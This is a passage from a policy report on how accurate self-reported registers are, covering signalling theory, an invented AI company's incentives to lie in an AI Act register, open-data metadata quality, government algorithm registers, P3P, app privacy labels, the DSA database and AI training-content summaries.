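Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that unravelling also requires both sides to agree on what counts as good news. A register has several kinds of reader. An employer may like software that rejects most applicants within seconds, while a regulator may see the same feature as a reason to investigate.

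Finally, disclosing nothing hurts a provider only if readers notice the omission and have reason to think badly of it. They may have no such reason when a recruitment tool is missing from the EU database, because the tool may not have had to register.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if nobody can verify it and lying carries no penalty. Sobel explains that cheap talk conveys no information if every sender wants the same response. Every provider of recruitment software would probably like regulators to treat its product as low-risk. If writing "narrow procedural task" achieved this at no risk to the provider, they would all write it, and regulators would learn nothing.

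Often, however, the two sides' interests partly overlap. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that the sender then reveals only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more informative the message can be.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a formula for a simple case. Suppose a provider knows what percentage of an employer's applications its software can handle well, and every percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The employer wants to use the software for exactly that percentage. The provider charges per application, so it wants slightly more use, but not too much, because failures could cost it the contract. The ranges then follow this rule:

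width of the next range = width of this range + 4 × the extra use the provider wants

| Extra use the provider wants | Most detailed set of believable ranges |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 percentage points | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 percentage points or more | 0–100, which conveys nothing |

In the middle row, a provider whose software can handle 30% of applications wants the employer to use it for 40%. The employer uses the software for 15%, the middle of the lower range, if the provider reports "low", and for 65% if the provider reports "high". Both figures are 25 points from what the provider wants, so a provider switches from "low" to "high" at 30%.

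Requiring an exact figure doesn't help. If employers believed the figures, a provider whose software could handle 50% would enter 60%. Employers would learn to discount the figures, and providers would inflate them further. Even if an entry were given to two decimal places, a careful reader would learn only that the true figure is above 30%.

### When a false entry pays

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. Official registers are somewhere in between, because a provider can lie but may suffer for it. For a provider that cares only about money, a false entry pays if:

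gain > chance of being caught × loss if caught

The chance of being caught is itself a product:

chance of being caught = checking rate × exposure rate

The checking rate is the share of entries that an authority checks, and the exposure rate is the chance that a check reveals the falsehood.

AIEduX, the invented company that sells the exam supervisor Proctify, would earn €50,000 from a false entry but lose €500,000 in fines and cancelled contracts if caught. An authority has €200,000 a year to check a register of 2,000 entries. If the entries are loose prose, each check costs €1,000, so the authority can check 10% of them. With a common format, inspectors find the relevant facts faster, so a check costs €250 and the authority can check 40%.

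AIEduX might lie about the countries where it sells Proctify. An inspector can look for customers in countries it didn't list, so suppose that 80% of checks expose this lie. Or AIEduX might claim to have trained Proctify on data from 30,000 students when it used data from only 300. The inspector sees only documents that AIEduX wrote, so suppose that 2% of checks expose this lie.

| False statement | Form of the entries | Checking rate | Exposure rate | Expected loss | Does the lie pay? |
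|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | prose | 10% | 80% | €40,000 | yes |
| Countries | common format | 40% | 80% | €160,000 | no |
| Training data | prose | 10% | 2% | €1,000 | yes |
| Training data | common format | 40% | 2% | €4,000 | yes |

The common format makes the lie about countries unprofitable but hardly affects the lie about training data. Even if the authority checked every entry, the expected loss from the second lie would be only €10,000. At a checking rate of 40%, AIEduX would have to lose more than €6.25 million when caught to be deterred. The AI Act caps the fine for a small company with a turnover of €10 million at €300,000. Giving inspectors access to the training data would deter the lie much more, because checks would expose it more often.

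The benefit for the countries field isn't guaranteed either. The checking rate rises only if the authority spends its savings on more checks instead of cutting its budget. A searchable format also lets inspectors find suspicious entries and check them more often, but companies can learn which words attract attention and avoid them.

### Cheaper ways to mislead

A company that wants to mislead can usually do so without lying, because it can leave an optional field blank without breaking any rule, or give a vague answer that is hard to prove false.

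Suppose a form asks whether recruitment software ranks applicants, and a false "no" would earn the company €50,000. If inspectors check 40% of entries, checks expose 30% of the lies they cover, and a company caught lying loses €500,000, the expected loss is €60,000, which is more than the company would gain. Now suppose the form has only a free text field for the software's purpose, and the company enters "organises job applications". This reassures fewer readers, so it might earn €40,000. But an inspector who checks the entry can only ask for a clearer description, which costs the company €5,000, so the expected loss is €2,000. Heavy penalties for lying may therefore lead a company to be vague instead of truthful, unless the form prevents vague answers.

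Readers often misjudge complicated answers. In the laboratory experiment in *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complex to make their reports. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing those reports. According to *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, studies of company reports have found that managers sometimes add complexity to give more precise information and sometimes to make the reports harder to understand, so complexity alone doesn't prove bad intent.

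Companies can also mislead by choosing which true facts to report. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only a few of a seller's facts, the seller can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. If a provider tests its software on ten age groups and the form has room for three results, readers can expect to see the best three. A reader who knows that there were ten tests can infer that the other seven results are no better than the worst one shown. Besides saving inspectors time, a common format can stop the provider from choosing the flattering results by specifying which age groups to report.

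A provider may gain most by misclassifying its system. A recruitment company that wrongly declares its software exempt from the high-risk requirements avoids the cost of meeting them. It also skips most of the fields in which it might contradict itself, and it can still claim it made an honest mistake.

### The argument from later liability

The calculations so far cover official checks in a single year, but a dated public statement can remain a risk for much longer. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a leak, an accident or a lawsuit exposes AIEduX's false claim about 30,000 students. Over ten years, the chance is about 18%. If exposure would cost AIEduX €500,000, the expected loss is roughly €91,000, so the lie no longer pays unless AIEduX cares much less about later losses than about immediate gains. This holds only if somebody keeps the original entry, since AIEduX could otherwise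 quietly replace it. A common format also helps, because lawyers and journalists can compare the same field across years and competitors.

The early papers on unravelling offer some support for this view. Milgrom names truth-in-advertising laws as one reason why a seller might be unable to misreport data. Grossman leaves lying out of his analysis partly to find out what a duty to disclose would add to a law against lying.

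Grossman also showed how a company can make itself accountable for quality that nobody can verify directly, if both sides can observe the outcome later. A car maker can't easily prove how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns. AIEduX could similarly promise to compensate every student whom Proctify wrongly reports. Somebody would still have to establish that the student hadn't cheated, but the promise would probably be more informative than further text about training data.

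However, Grossman argued against broad duties to disclose. Securities law requires companies that issue new shares to disclose every fact that matters to a buyer. Buyers can sue over missing facts if something goes wrong, so companies publish so much in advance that readers can no longer tell good sellers from bad ones. Grossman urged "extreme caution" about his conclusion because it assumes that disclosing the important facts costs nothing. Short, fixed fields reduce the problem, since a provider can't bury a yes-or-no answer. But the instructions for use attached to high-risk entries could easily become too long in the same way.

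Fear of liability can also make companies say less, because lawyers may remove anything specific enough to be wrong, such as the number of students in AIEduX's training data.

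## How complete and accurate are catalogues kept by public bodies and volunteers?

Officials and volunteers who catalogue datasets gain almost nothing from false entries, yet their catalogues contain many faults, mostly from neglect and error. These faults suggest how unreliable a register of AI systems could be even if every provider were honest. However, most studies measure whether entries are complete and well-formed, and only a few compare entries with the data or systems they describe.

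### How data.europa.eu scores an entry

The European portal's quality tool, the Metadata Quality Assessment (MQA), gives a dataset's entry up to 405 points. data.europa.eu's *Metode for metadata-kvalitetsvurdering* (2026) divides the points into five groups:

| Group | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Findability | 100 | keywords, categories, the place and period the data cover |
| Accessibility | 100 | a download link, and links that open |
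| Interoperability | 110 | file format, media type, compliance with DCAT-AP |
| Reusability | 75 | licence, access rights, contact point, publisher |
| Context | 20 | file size, dates, a statement of rights |

Entries with at least 351 points are rated "Excellent", those with 221 to 350 "Good", those with 121 to 220 "Sufficient", and the rest "Bad". Many of the points are for fields that DCAT-AP leaves optional, because the portal's operators believe good metadata requires more than the mandatory fields. An entry with just a title and a description would earn only the 30 points for compliance.

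Two tests, worth 80 points together, check whether links open. For the other 325 points, the software checks only what the publisher has entered. Most of these tests check only whether a field has a value, so one keyword earns as many points as ten keywords. The software decides whether a file is machine-readable by looking up its stated format in a list, so a publisher can gain 20 points by wrongly labelling a PDF as a CSV file.

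The tool also assumes that all distributions of a dataset have the same content, and counts only the best one when it scores interoperability. If the ministry offers its bridge inspections as a spreadsheet and a map file, and the map file leaves out half the bridges, the omission doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the bridge entry complies with DCAT-AP and has a working link, a publisher, a contact point and two dates. It earns 120 points and is rated "Bad". An official then adds keywords, a category, a place, a period and a licence from the official list, which earn another 130 points and raise the rating to "Good". The entry would get the same 250 points if the official guessed the period wrongly and picked the wrong licence. Its score would have more than doubled even though the official had added two false statements to an entry that was entirely true.

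The portal's dashboard of 9 February 2026 shows the results of four tests beside each catalogue's overall rating. Italy's national portal, one of only three catalogues rated "Excellent", scored 97% for DCAT-AP compliance and 80% for machine readability, and about 70% of its links worked. The catalogue of the European Research Council Executive Agency, which manages EU research grants, scored 0% on all four tests but was rated "Good", because an entry that fails all four loses 130 points and can still have 275. Greece's national portal scored 100% for both compliance and machine readability but was rated only "Sufficient", presumably because its entries leave many other fields empty.

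data.europa.eu's *Enhancing metadata quality across Europe* says the tool helps users to "confidently rely on accurate data". That claim is too strong, since none of the tests compares a description with the data. The scores still help a portal manager find publishers that leave out licences or let their links break.

### What countries report and what software finds

Automatic tests can also be compared with what officials say about their own portals. The *2025 Open Data Maturity Report* (Page, Behrooz and Presse, 2025) scored European countries on their answers to a questionnaire. The average quality score of the 27 EU members rose by four percentage points to 83%. As a pilot, the report also collected MQA results for the main national catalogues on 28 November 2025, but didn't count them towards the scores.

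| Topic | EU countries that report over 90% | Distributions that passed the automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| DCAT-AP compliance | 25 of 27, for mandatory classes | 26% |
| Licence information | 22 of 27 | 54% |
| Structured licence information | 23 of 27 | 15%, for a match with an official list |
| Machine-readable format | 17 of 27, for formats that are also open | 33% |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The questionnaire's first question about compliance covered only mandatory classes, whereas an entry fails the automatic test if it has a single fault anywhere. The test could run only on catalogues that supply their metadata as RDF. It checked the European portal's copies, which may have lost information in the transfer, and it included some countries outside the EU. A few very large catalogues with poor metadata could also lower the test's overall percentage, while each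 country counts once in the questionnaire.

These differences explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The questionnaire and test results were far apart even on something as simple as whether a licence is present. Some officials may have judged their portals by the rules that publishers should follow instead of counting the entries that follow them.

Neither comparison with the previous year nor the rise in the questionnaire score settles whether metadata are improving. Data.europa.eu's *2024 Open Data Maturity Report* (2025) found that, on 31 October 2024, 65% of distributions were machine-readable and 46% had a licence from an official list. A year later, the figures were 33% and 15%. DCAT-AP compliance rose from 21% to 26%, and the share with licence information hardly changed. The sharp falls don't prove that entries got worse, because the portal was recalibrating its method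 in 2024 and the two tests covered different countries.

### Comparing entries with the data

The best-known early study of open data metadata, *Automated Quality Assessment of Metadata across Open Data Portals* (Neumaier, Umbrich and Polleres, 2015), covered portals far beyond Europe. Its software copied the metadata of 261 portals every week and converted it to DCAT. The main results come from a February 2016 snapshot of 1.1 million datasets, with links to 2.1 million different files or pages.

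At over 95% of the portals, nearly all links had the correct form of a web address, but only 78% of links worked when the software tried to open them. Another 15% returned an error because the request had failed or the content was unavailable. More than half of those errors came from portals whose servers didn't support the type of request the researchers had used, so some of the data that seemed to be missing were probably there.

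Contact details had a similar problem. Half of the portals gave some contact information for nearly all their datasets, but only a fifth gave a valid email address for nearly all of them. A name without an email address fills the field but doesn't help a reader who wants to report an error. About 45% of the portals had no licence information.

Some scores depended more on the portal's software than on its publishers. Portals running Socrata software offered every dataset in the same six formats, described by twelve labels. Two of the labels weren't in the official register of media types, so almost all of these portals scored about 0.8 for valid formats. Socrata's developer could have raised that score for all its customers by correcting the two labels, without any official looking at a dataset.

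Neumaier and colleagues also defined two accuracy tests to compare a file's stated format and size with the actual file. They left both out of the evaluation because the software would have had to download every file. Sizes reported by the servers could not replace the downloads, because about 22% of files had no reported size and some of the reported sizes might have been for compressed copies. The study therefore measured completeness, format and working links, but not whether a working link led to the data described.

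Nogueras-Iso came closer to that question in *Quality of Metadata in Open Data Portals*. The study extended a method for checking geographic metadata to DCAT, applied it to the Spanish government's catalogue, and compared the results with the MQA's. Judging how precisely an entry describes its dataset takes more work than checking for a blank field, so this approach suits a single catalogue or a sample better than a weekly check of 261 portals.

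### The licences of AI training datasets

A stated licence is easier to check than most descriptions, because the dataset's creators have often published the original terms. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, compared stated licences with the original terms for more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. Its members started from pages on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, then traced each dataset back to its creators' own paper, website or repository.

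The group found that the sharing sites omitted the licence for over 70% of datasets, and it reported error rates above 50%. The errors often made a licence look more permissive than the creators intended. The group then checked the original sources and reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%, so many of the missing licences existed but nobody had copied them to the sharing sites.

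Few of the people responsible for these errors had much to gain from them. Developers often repackage other people's datasets, and may give a collection of dozens a single licence even though the originals have different terms. A start-up that filters a sharing site for data licensed for commercial use may then train on text whose creators allowed only academic use. If the start-up copied that licence into an MLDCAT-AP entry, the entry would be well-formed and honestly reported but would misstate the creators' terms.

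The audit measured accuracy only by whether a sharing site repeated what the creators had stated, and creators can be mistaken. For example, somebody who collects newspaper articles from the web and releases them under an open licence may have had no right to license them. Checking that would mean tracing the text to its owners, which is much harder than finding the creators' web page.

### How corrections spread or get lost

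When someone corrects an entry, every catalogue that copied it needs the new version. In the questionnaire that Page and colleagues used, 21 EU countries reported that a change at the source usually appears on the national portal in less than a day. Five reported less than a week, and Greece reported more than a month. If the transport ministry corrects the licence listed for its bridge inspection data and the national portal updates daily, a European portal that harvests weekly could show the old licence for another week.

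These times matter less for entries that officials maintain by hand. Only five EU countries obtain all the metadata on their national portals automatically from the source. Elsewhere, when someone corrects a ministry's own catalogue, an official may have to repeat the correction by hand on the portal. If that official doesn't know about the first correction, the two versions can differ for years.

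Converting metadata between formats can reintroduce a fault even after the source has been corrected. France collects many entries from regional and specialist map portals, which use a different metadata standard, and converts them with a script from SEMIC. The French team found recurring problems with licences, data services and contact points, and fixed some in the original metadata and others during harvesting. A fix during harvesting repairs only the French copy, so another catalogue that collects the same entry with a different script may still contain the error.

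The team also tested how its national catalogue presented entries to data.europa.eu and found inconsistencies in the output, which France then corrected. An official who looked only at the French portal might never have noticed them.

Harvesting can also make neglected entries look current. France and Norway both reported old descriptions that nobody had properly updated since DCAT-AP came into wide use. A portal that harvests nightly copies such a description each time and logs a successful update. The date of the last harvest therefore does not show when somebody last compared the description with the data.

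### Government registers of algorithms

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms and AI systems their agencies use. Officials risk more by reporting these systems than by reporting bridge inspections, because an entry can draw criticism. They also have more reason to omit a system than to lie about it, and auditors have found many omissions.

The Dutch government set up its Algorithm Register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, aided by algorithms, wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, only 5% of which were in the register. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), 120 of the 433 were in regular use and 167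 were still experimental.

The rules don't require every system to be in the register, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* points out, so the 5% isn't a rate of compliance. Five per cent of 433 is about 22 systems. Even if all of them were in regular use, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of the systems in regular use. The count came from the organisations' answers, so it would miss any system they forgot or didn't regard as AI.

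The auditors' 5% figure measures only how complete the register is, but some of their other findings bear on the accuracy of its entries. The government didn't know whether many of its systems worked as intended, and for more than half of them, the organisations said they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks. Even an honest official can't enter a reliable error rate or list of risks if nobody has looked for them. The Netherlands Court of Audit also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Presumably a lower classification means less work, so public bodies have a milder version of the motive a company has to exempt its own product under the AI Act.

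In the UK, officials describe such systems in a fixed template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021. Few departments used it while it was voluntary, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would be mandatory for central departments. By January 2025, the public site had 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office had surveyed 87 public bodies and counted 74 AI uses in operation. The two figures cover somewhat different organisations and periods, but they suggest that most systems still had no record nearly a year after the announcement.

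US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official instructions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 20 agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three had none. Only five of the 20 provided complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not indicating whether a use was planned or already in operation.

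This review mainly measured completeness and agreement with the instructions. It found some false entries, since two inventories included uses the agencies later decided weren't AI. But an auditor who starts from an inventory can find gaps in its entries more easily than uses the agency never listed. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports* notes that Stanford researchers and its own reporters had found similar faults earlier.

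The missing information made it hard to tell how many of the listed uses were in operation. In GAO's detailed figures, 228 uses were in operation, 516 were planned, 151 had some other status, such as exploratory, and 346 were at an unknown stage. The number in operation could therefore have been anywhere from 228 to 574. GAO described most of the uses as planned, but the 516 known to be planned were only 42% of the total.

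GAO recommended that all 15 agencies update their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded in March 2024 with its 2023 inventory, which GAO found still had gaps. Several other departments promised to finish by the end of 2024. In July 2025, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that the number of listed uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled. Agencies were using much more AI by then, so the higher count doesn't show how much of the growth came from better reporting. Reported uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, grew ninefold from 2023 to 2024.

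### What has improved entries

New software has produced the largest reported gains. Albania rebuilt its national data portal with a form that covers all the required DCAT-AP fields. It also converted its old entries to the new format, though this doesn't correct their contents. Its quality score rose by 61 percentage points in a year, according to Page and colleagues, and it reported over 90% compliance with DCAT-AP. Malta gained 31 points, partly through a new version of its portal. However, the automatic tests left out both countries because their main catalogues couldn't be found on the European portal.

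The evidence from Greece is stronger. The country's score rose by 16 points after it introduced a new portal. The European dashboard, which runs on software outside Greece's control, later rated that portal 100% for DCAT-AP compliance and machine readability, confirming that the format had improved.

Portals in Latvia, Malta, Slovenia and Slovakia now refuse to publish datasets with incomplete metadata. This reduces blank fields, but publishers can still enter filler. In Ukraine, people review datasets before they go online, and a reviewer may notice that a description is too vague to be useful.

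Feedback and practical help address the reason countries most often give for non-compliance, which is that publishers lack training, awareness or expertise. Stricter rules don't teach publishers how to comply. Spain's portal team provided support more than 700 times to 159 organisations in the period covered by the 2025 report. Luxembourg tests links to outside data every month and contacts the organisation responsible if one is broken. data.europa.eu describes this as effective and gives the example of Luxembourg's weather service. The method works partly because nobody disputes that a broken link is a fault, and it is obvious who should fix it. Lithuania sends publishers an automatic reminder when an update is overdue.

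Albania's portal also detects the media type and size of each file automatically. This improves accuracy as well as completeness, because an official can't mistype a value that software takes directly from the file. It would have prevented the date in Helsingborg's file size field. A register of AI models could calculate the size and checksum of any model file a provider uploads, but it couldn't work out the model's intended purpose this way.

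## What happened when companies described themselves in machine-readable form?

Officials gain little from a false catalogue entry, but a company that describes its own product often has something to sell or hide. Since 2002, companies have made disclosures in several machine-readable formats, and researchers have compared these disclosures with other evidence. How much the comparison can prove depends on the evidence. If an app sends a user's location to a server and its label doesn't mention location, the label is wrong. If two reports by the same company disagree, at least one is wrong, but an outsider may not know which. If a company writes that it "may use" a filter, nobody can show the statement is false.

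### P3P: codes written for a browser

W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 so that websites could state their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. A site could offer a full policy as a file, and it could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes about the data in its cookies. For example, TEL meant that the site used the data for telemarketing, and FIN meant that the data included financial information.

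Microsoft built a check of the codes into Internet Explorer. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected a third-party cookie, meaning one from a company other than the site on the screen, if it had no compact policy or if the codes showed that the company collected personal data without giving the user a choice. Losing cookies could break parts of a site and cut off data that the company used, so companies had a strong reason to post codes that the browser would accept, whether or not the codes were true.

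For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. They couldn't inspect how so many companies handled data, so they used software to check the codes themselves for three kinds of fault: codes not in the standard, missing required codes, and contradictory codes. They found at least one fault at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Missing codes were the most common fault, at 19% of sites. A few hosts with many sites accounted for much of the total, and six domains produced about 40% of the faulty policies.

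Some faults were plainly typos, such as TIA instead of TAI, but others are hard to explain that way. Amazon's whole compact policy was the invented code AMZN. Facebook's was HONK in 2009 and DSP LAW in 2010. The latter says only that a law named in its privacy policy governs disputes. Internet Explorer accepted both AMZN and DSP LAW because it checked only for unacceptable combinations of codes and ignored unrecognised codes. It let through 98% of the faulty policies. A SHACL validator has a similar weakness, since it reports no fault when a rule has nothing to test.

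Many administrators copied their codes from elsewhere. Microsoft's support site suggested a string of three codes as a way around a problem with cookies in framed pages. Leon and colleagues found this string on 2,756 sites, although it lacked two required groups of codes. A post on the technical publisher O'Reilly's blog recommended a string of eleven codes that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared on 4,360 sites. Together, the two strings accounted for more than a fifth of all the policies in the study.

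The O'Reilly string is the more instructive of the two because it had none of the faults that the study's software could detect, so the software counted all 4,360 sites that used it as fault-free. The researchers checked 30 of these sites by hand. They found a written privacy policy at only 15, and none of the 15 policies properly matched the codes. If all 4,360 sites misdescribed themselves, the share of sites with a wrong policy would rise from 34% to 47%.

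Leon and colleagues suggested that companies would have corrected their codes if Internet Explorer had rejected faulty ones, but that errors harder for software to detect might then have become more common. The second effect seems likely, since companies could already copy a string that a stricter browser would accept.

P3P required sites to declare what they did, so leaving out the code for a practice amounted to denying it. Facebook's two codes therefore implied that it collected no data with its cookie. Hulu went further and included a code for collecting no identifiable data, although its written policy said that it linked such data to cookies. An earlier study that Cranor worked on compared full P3P policies with written ones at 21 popular sites and found conflicts at every site. These comparisons alone can't show which of a company's two statements was false, but the codes probably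 were, because a company has little reason to invent an admission in its written policy.

Regulators and certifiers did little about faulty policies. In 2002, officials from several countries had agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. That year, a proposal circulated for adding a code to compact policies that would mean, in effect, "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a W3C mailing list that unknown codes don't change a policy's meaning, so the site would still be making a statement about its practices, and that many people thought the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would regard the trick as deceptive. Eight years later, the FTC had still not acted against any company over a false machine-readable policy. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34%) had faults, the same rate as in the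 whole study.

The codes came up again in December 2015, when Perrin Aikens Davis attached the study by Leon and colleagues as an exhibit to a filing in a lawsuit over Facebook's tracking of internet users. This somewhat supports the argument that a public statement can become a liability years later, though thirteen years had passed since regulators called the policies binding. People also continued to propose machine-readable privacy notices. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, described many proposals for notices that browsers and phones could turn into simple icons, because so few people could understand written policies.

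### Privacy labels on apps

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020. Every app in its store has one, modelled on the nutrition labels on food and filled in by the app's developer. The developer selects which of 32 kinds of data the app collects, such as precise location or email address, and which of six purposes the data is used for, such as analytics or advertising by other companies. Apple requires developers to disclose every purpose and to include data that other companies' software collects inside the app. Apple says it has not verified the answers.

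An honest label can drive users away, since some people avoid apps that collect a lot of data. But a label, unlike a P3P code, describes something outsiders can observe. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, built a system that automatically ran iPhone apps, recorded which data they sent over the internet and compared this with each app's label. It completed the test on 5,102 apps and found that 3,423 of the labels (67%) didn't match.

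| Fault in the label | Apps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out data that the app collects | 3,281 | The app sends precise location, but the label doesn't list it |
| Gives a different purpose | 1,628 | The label says the developer's own advertising, but the data go to other advertisers |
| Gives only some of the purposes | 677 | The label says analytics, but the developer also uses the data for advertising |

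The figures add up to more than 3,423 because many apps had several faults. The first figure is stronger evidence than the other two because it rests on data that the researchers saw leaving the phone. The other two depend on why the developer wanted the data, which the system inferred with a trained model.

The 67% is probably higher than the rate for the whole store. The researchers couldn't run all of the more than 366,000 apps they had collected, so they concentrated on apps that used sensitive functions of the phone or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies. Even so, a large number of apps, 3,281, had labels that left out data. They often included games and educational apps, which many children use.

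It is unclear how many of these developers lied, because developers often don't know what data their apps collect. Apps usually contain ready-made software from other companies, for instance to count users or show advertisements. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 prominent suppliers of such software gave developers on filling in the label. It was wrong in nine cases, inadequate in four and vague in one. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise location through 76 of the apps but didn't tell developers to declare it, so a developer who followed its advice would have published a false label in good faith.

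The researchers also left out the part of the label where developers disclose whether they link data to a user's identity. Developers usually do this linking on their own servers, where nobody testing a phone can see it. For example, Apple's Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier and look alike from the phone, but only the News label lists the identifier as linked to the user.

### Moderation decisions in the EU's database

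The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain each moderation decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms file these explanations, called statements of reasons, in a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave totals for periods of six months or more, whereas the database records individual decisions. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) described this as revolutionary.

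The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database is the closest precedent for the AI Act's database, because companies must file by law, the Commission runs the system, and entries follow a fixed schema with mandatory and optional fields. It is also far larger. In the first 100 days, 16 very large platforms filed almost 1.5 billion statements. Google Shopping filed more than a billion of them, and the fashion retailer Zalando filed nine.

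Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements from eight social media platforms. They couldn't see the moderated posts, so they compared the statements with the periodic moderation reports that the DSA also requires each platform to publish. The clearest differences concerned whether people or software had made the decisions.

| Platform | Its own report | Its entries in the database |
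|---|---|---|
| X | Automated means for 74% of actions on accounts and 37% on content | No automation at all |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, not counting ads | 95% automatic |
| Facebook | 94% of removals automatic | No fully automated decisions, 99% partly automated |
| Instagram | 98% of removals automatic | No fully automated decisions, 93% partly automated |

The reports and the entries cover periods that only partly overlap, which could explain small differences but is unlikely to explain these. The cause probably varies from case to case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has human reviewers check its software's accuracy, and may therefore have concluded that its decisions were only partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues disagree, since no person takes part in the decision itself. The platforms used the three words differently even though they all chose from the same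 controlled list.

X's entries had other oddities. In its report, X counted 2.05 million actions in 54 days, or about 38,000 a day, but it filed only 466,400 in the database in 100 days, or about 4,700 a day. According to the entries, 99.8% of the moderated content was synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and X acted on every item the day it was posted. One innocent explanation for the missing automation is that X filed only decisions made by its staff, in which case most decisions would be absent and the rest correctly labelled. But it is hard to believe that staff acted on every item the same day. During the study period, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over several matters, including its moderation.

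The entries that are easiest to prove false seem to have been an honest mistake. Snapchat attributed several hundred reports of illegal content to "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint under the DSA, before any authority had appointed one. Snapchat had apparently confused them with its own internal programme of the same name.

Omissions were far more common than contradictions. None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the content, although most can detect the language and use it to sell advertising. Trujillo and colleagues presume that the platforms skipped the field simply because they could. Platforms also chose "other" when a list included a more exact option. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, always "other", and explained that its "mapping has not yet been completed".

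The schema was partly at fault. Platforms often suspend whole accounts, but the list of content types had no option for an account, so Facebook and Instagram entered "other" for more than half of their decisions. One date field could mean either the day an item was posted or the day the account was opened, so nobody could reliably calculate how fast a platform had reacted. The Commission had consulted 48 organisations about a draft in mid-2023, which left platforms only a few months to adapt their systems. Trujillo and colleagues recommended making the field for the specific type of violation mandatory, and recording separately what broke the rules and what the platform acted against. The second change would both help honest platforms and expose careless ones.

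Kaushal and colleagues had studied a sample of 131 million statements from a wider range of platforms. Trujillo and colleagues report that Kaushal's team found inconsistencies and possible manipulation, and thought the database needed other transparency measures and firm enforcement alongside it. Platforms' periodic reports, one such measure, have since become more useful because the EU now has official templates for them. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a consistency test of Instagram's data, lists these templates among its sources. If all platforms report in the same categories, researchers can repeat these comparisons with less guesswork.

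### What AI developers publish about their models

AI developers have described their models in public for years, mostly in prose and mostly by choice. The largest study of model cards covered 32,111 of them on Hugging Face. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the study found that only 44% of models had a card, and that the cards seldom had the structure or contents that the guidelines recommend. Many of those models come from students and hobbyists, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about large companies.

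The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the large companies. Its first edition, in 2023, gave ten developers an average of 37 points out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). For the second edition, the researchers asked 19 developers to report on 100 indicators themselves. Fourteen did, so the average of 58 leaves out those least willing to answer. The 2025 average was 40, slightly above the 2023 average, though the companies and the criteria have changed between editions.

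Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but say little about their methods, seldom involve outsiders and rarely give enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. Companies also seldom report how much the test questions overlap with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being able to solve similar new ones, so a company can publish an accurate test score and still mislead buyers about its model.

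Since August 2025, providers that release a general-purpose model in the EU have also had to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The template is a six-page text document that mixes fixed questions with free text. For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce this requirement. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models without a meaningful summary.

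Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five documents, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded each on 242 points, such as whether it gave the provider's name and contact details and whether an answer was clear. The public Swiss project Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Microsoft's Phi-4 model came with a file that the company had not labelled as the required summary, and that file got 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft didn't answer the question and wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

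More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its powers. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the grades, had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, plus 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it.

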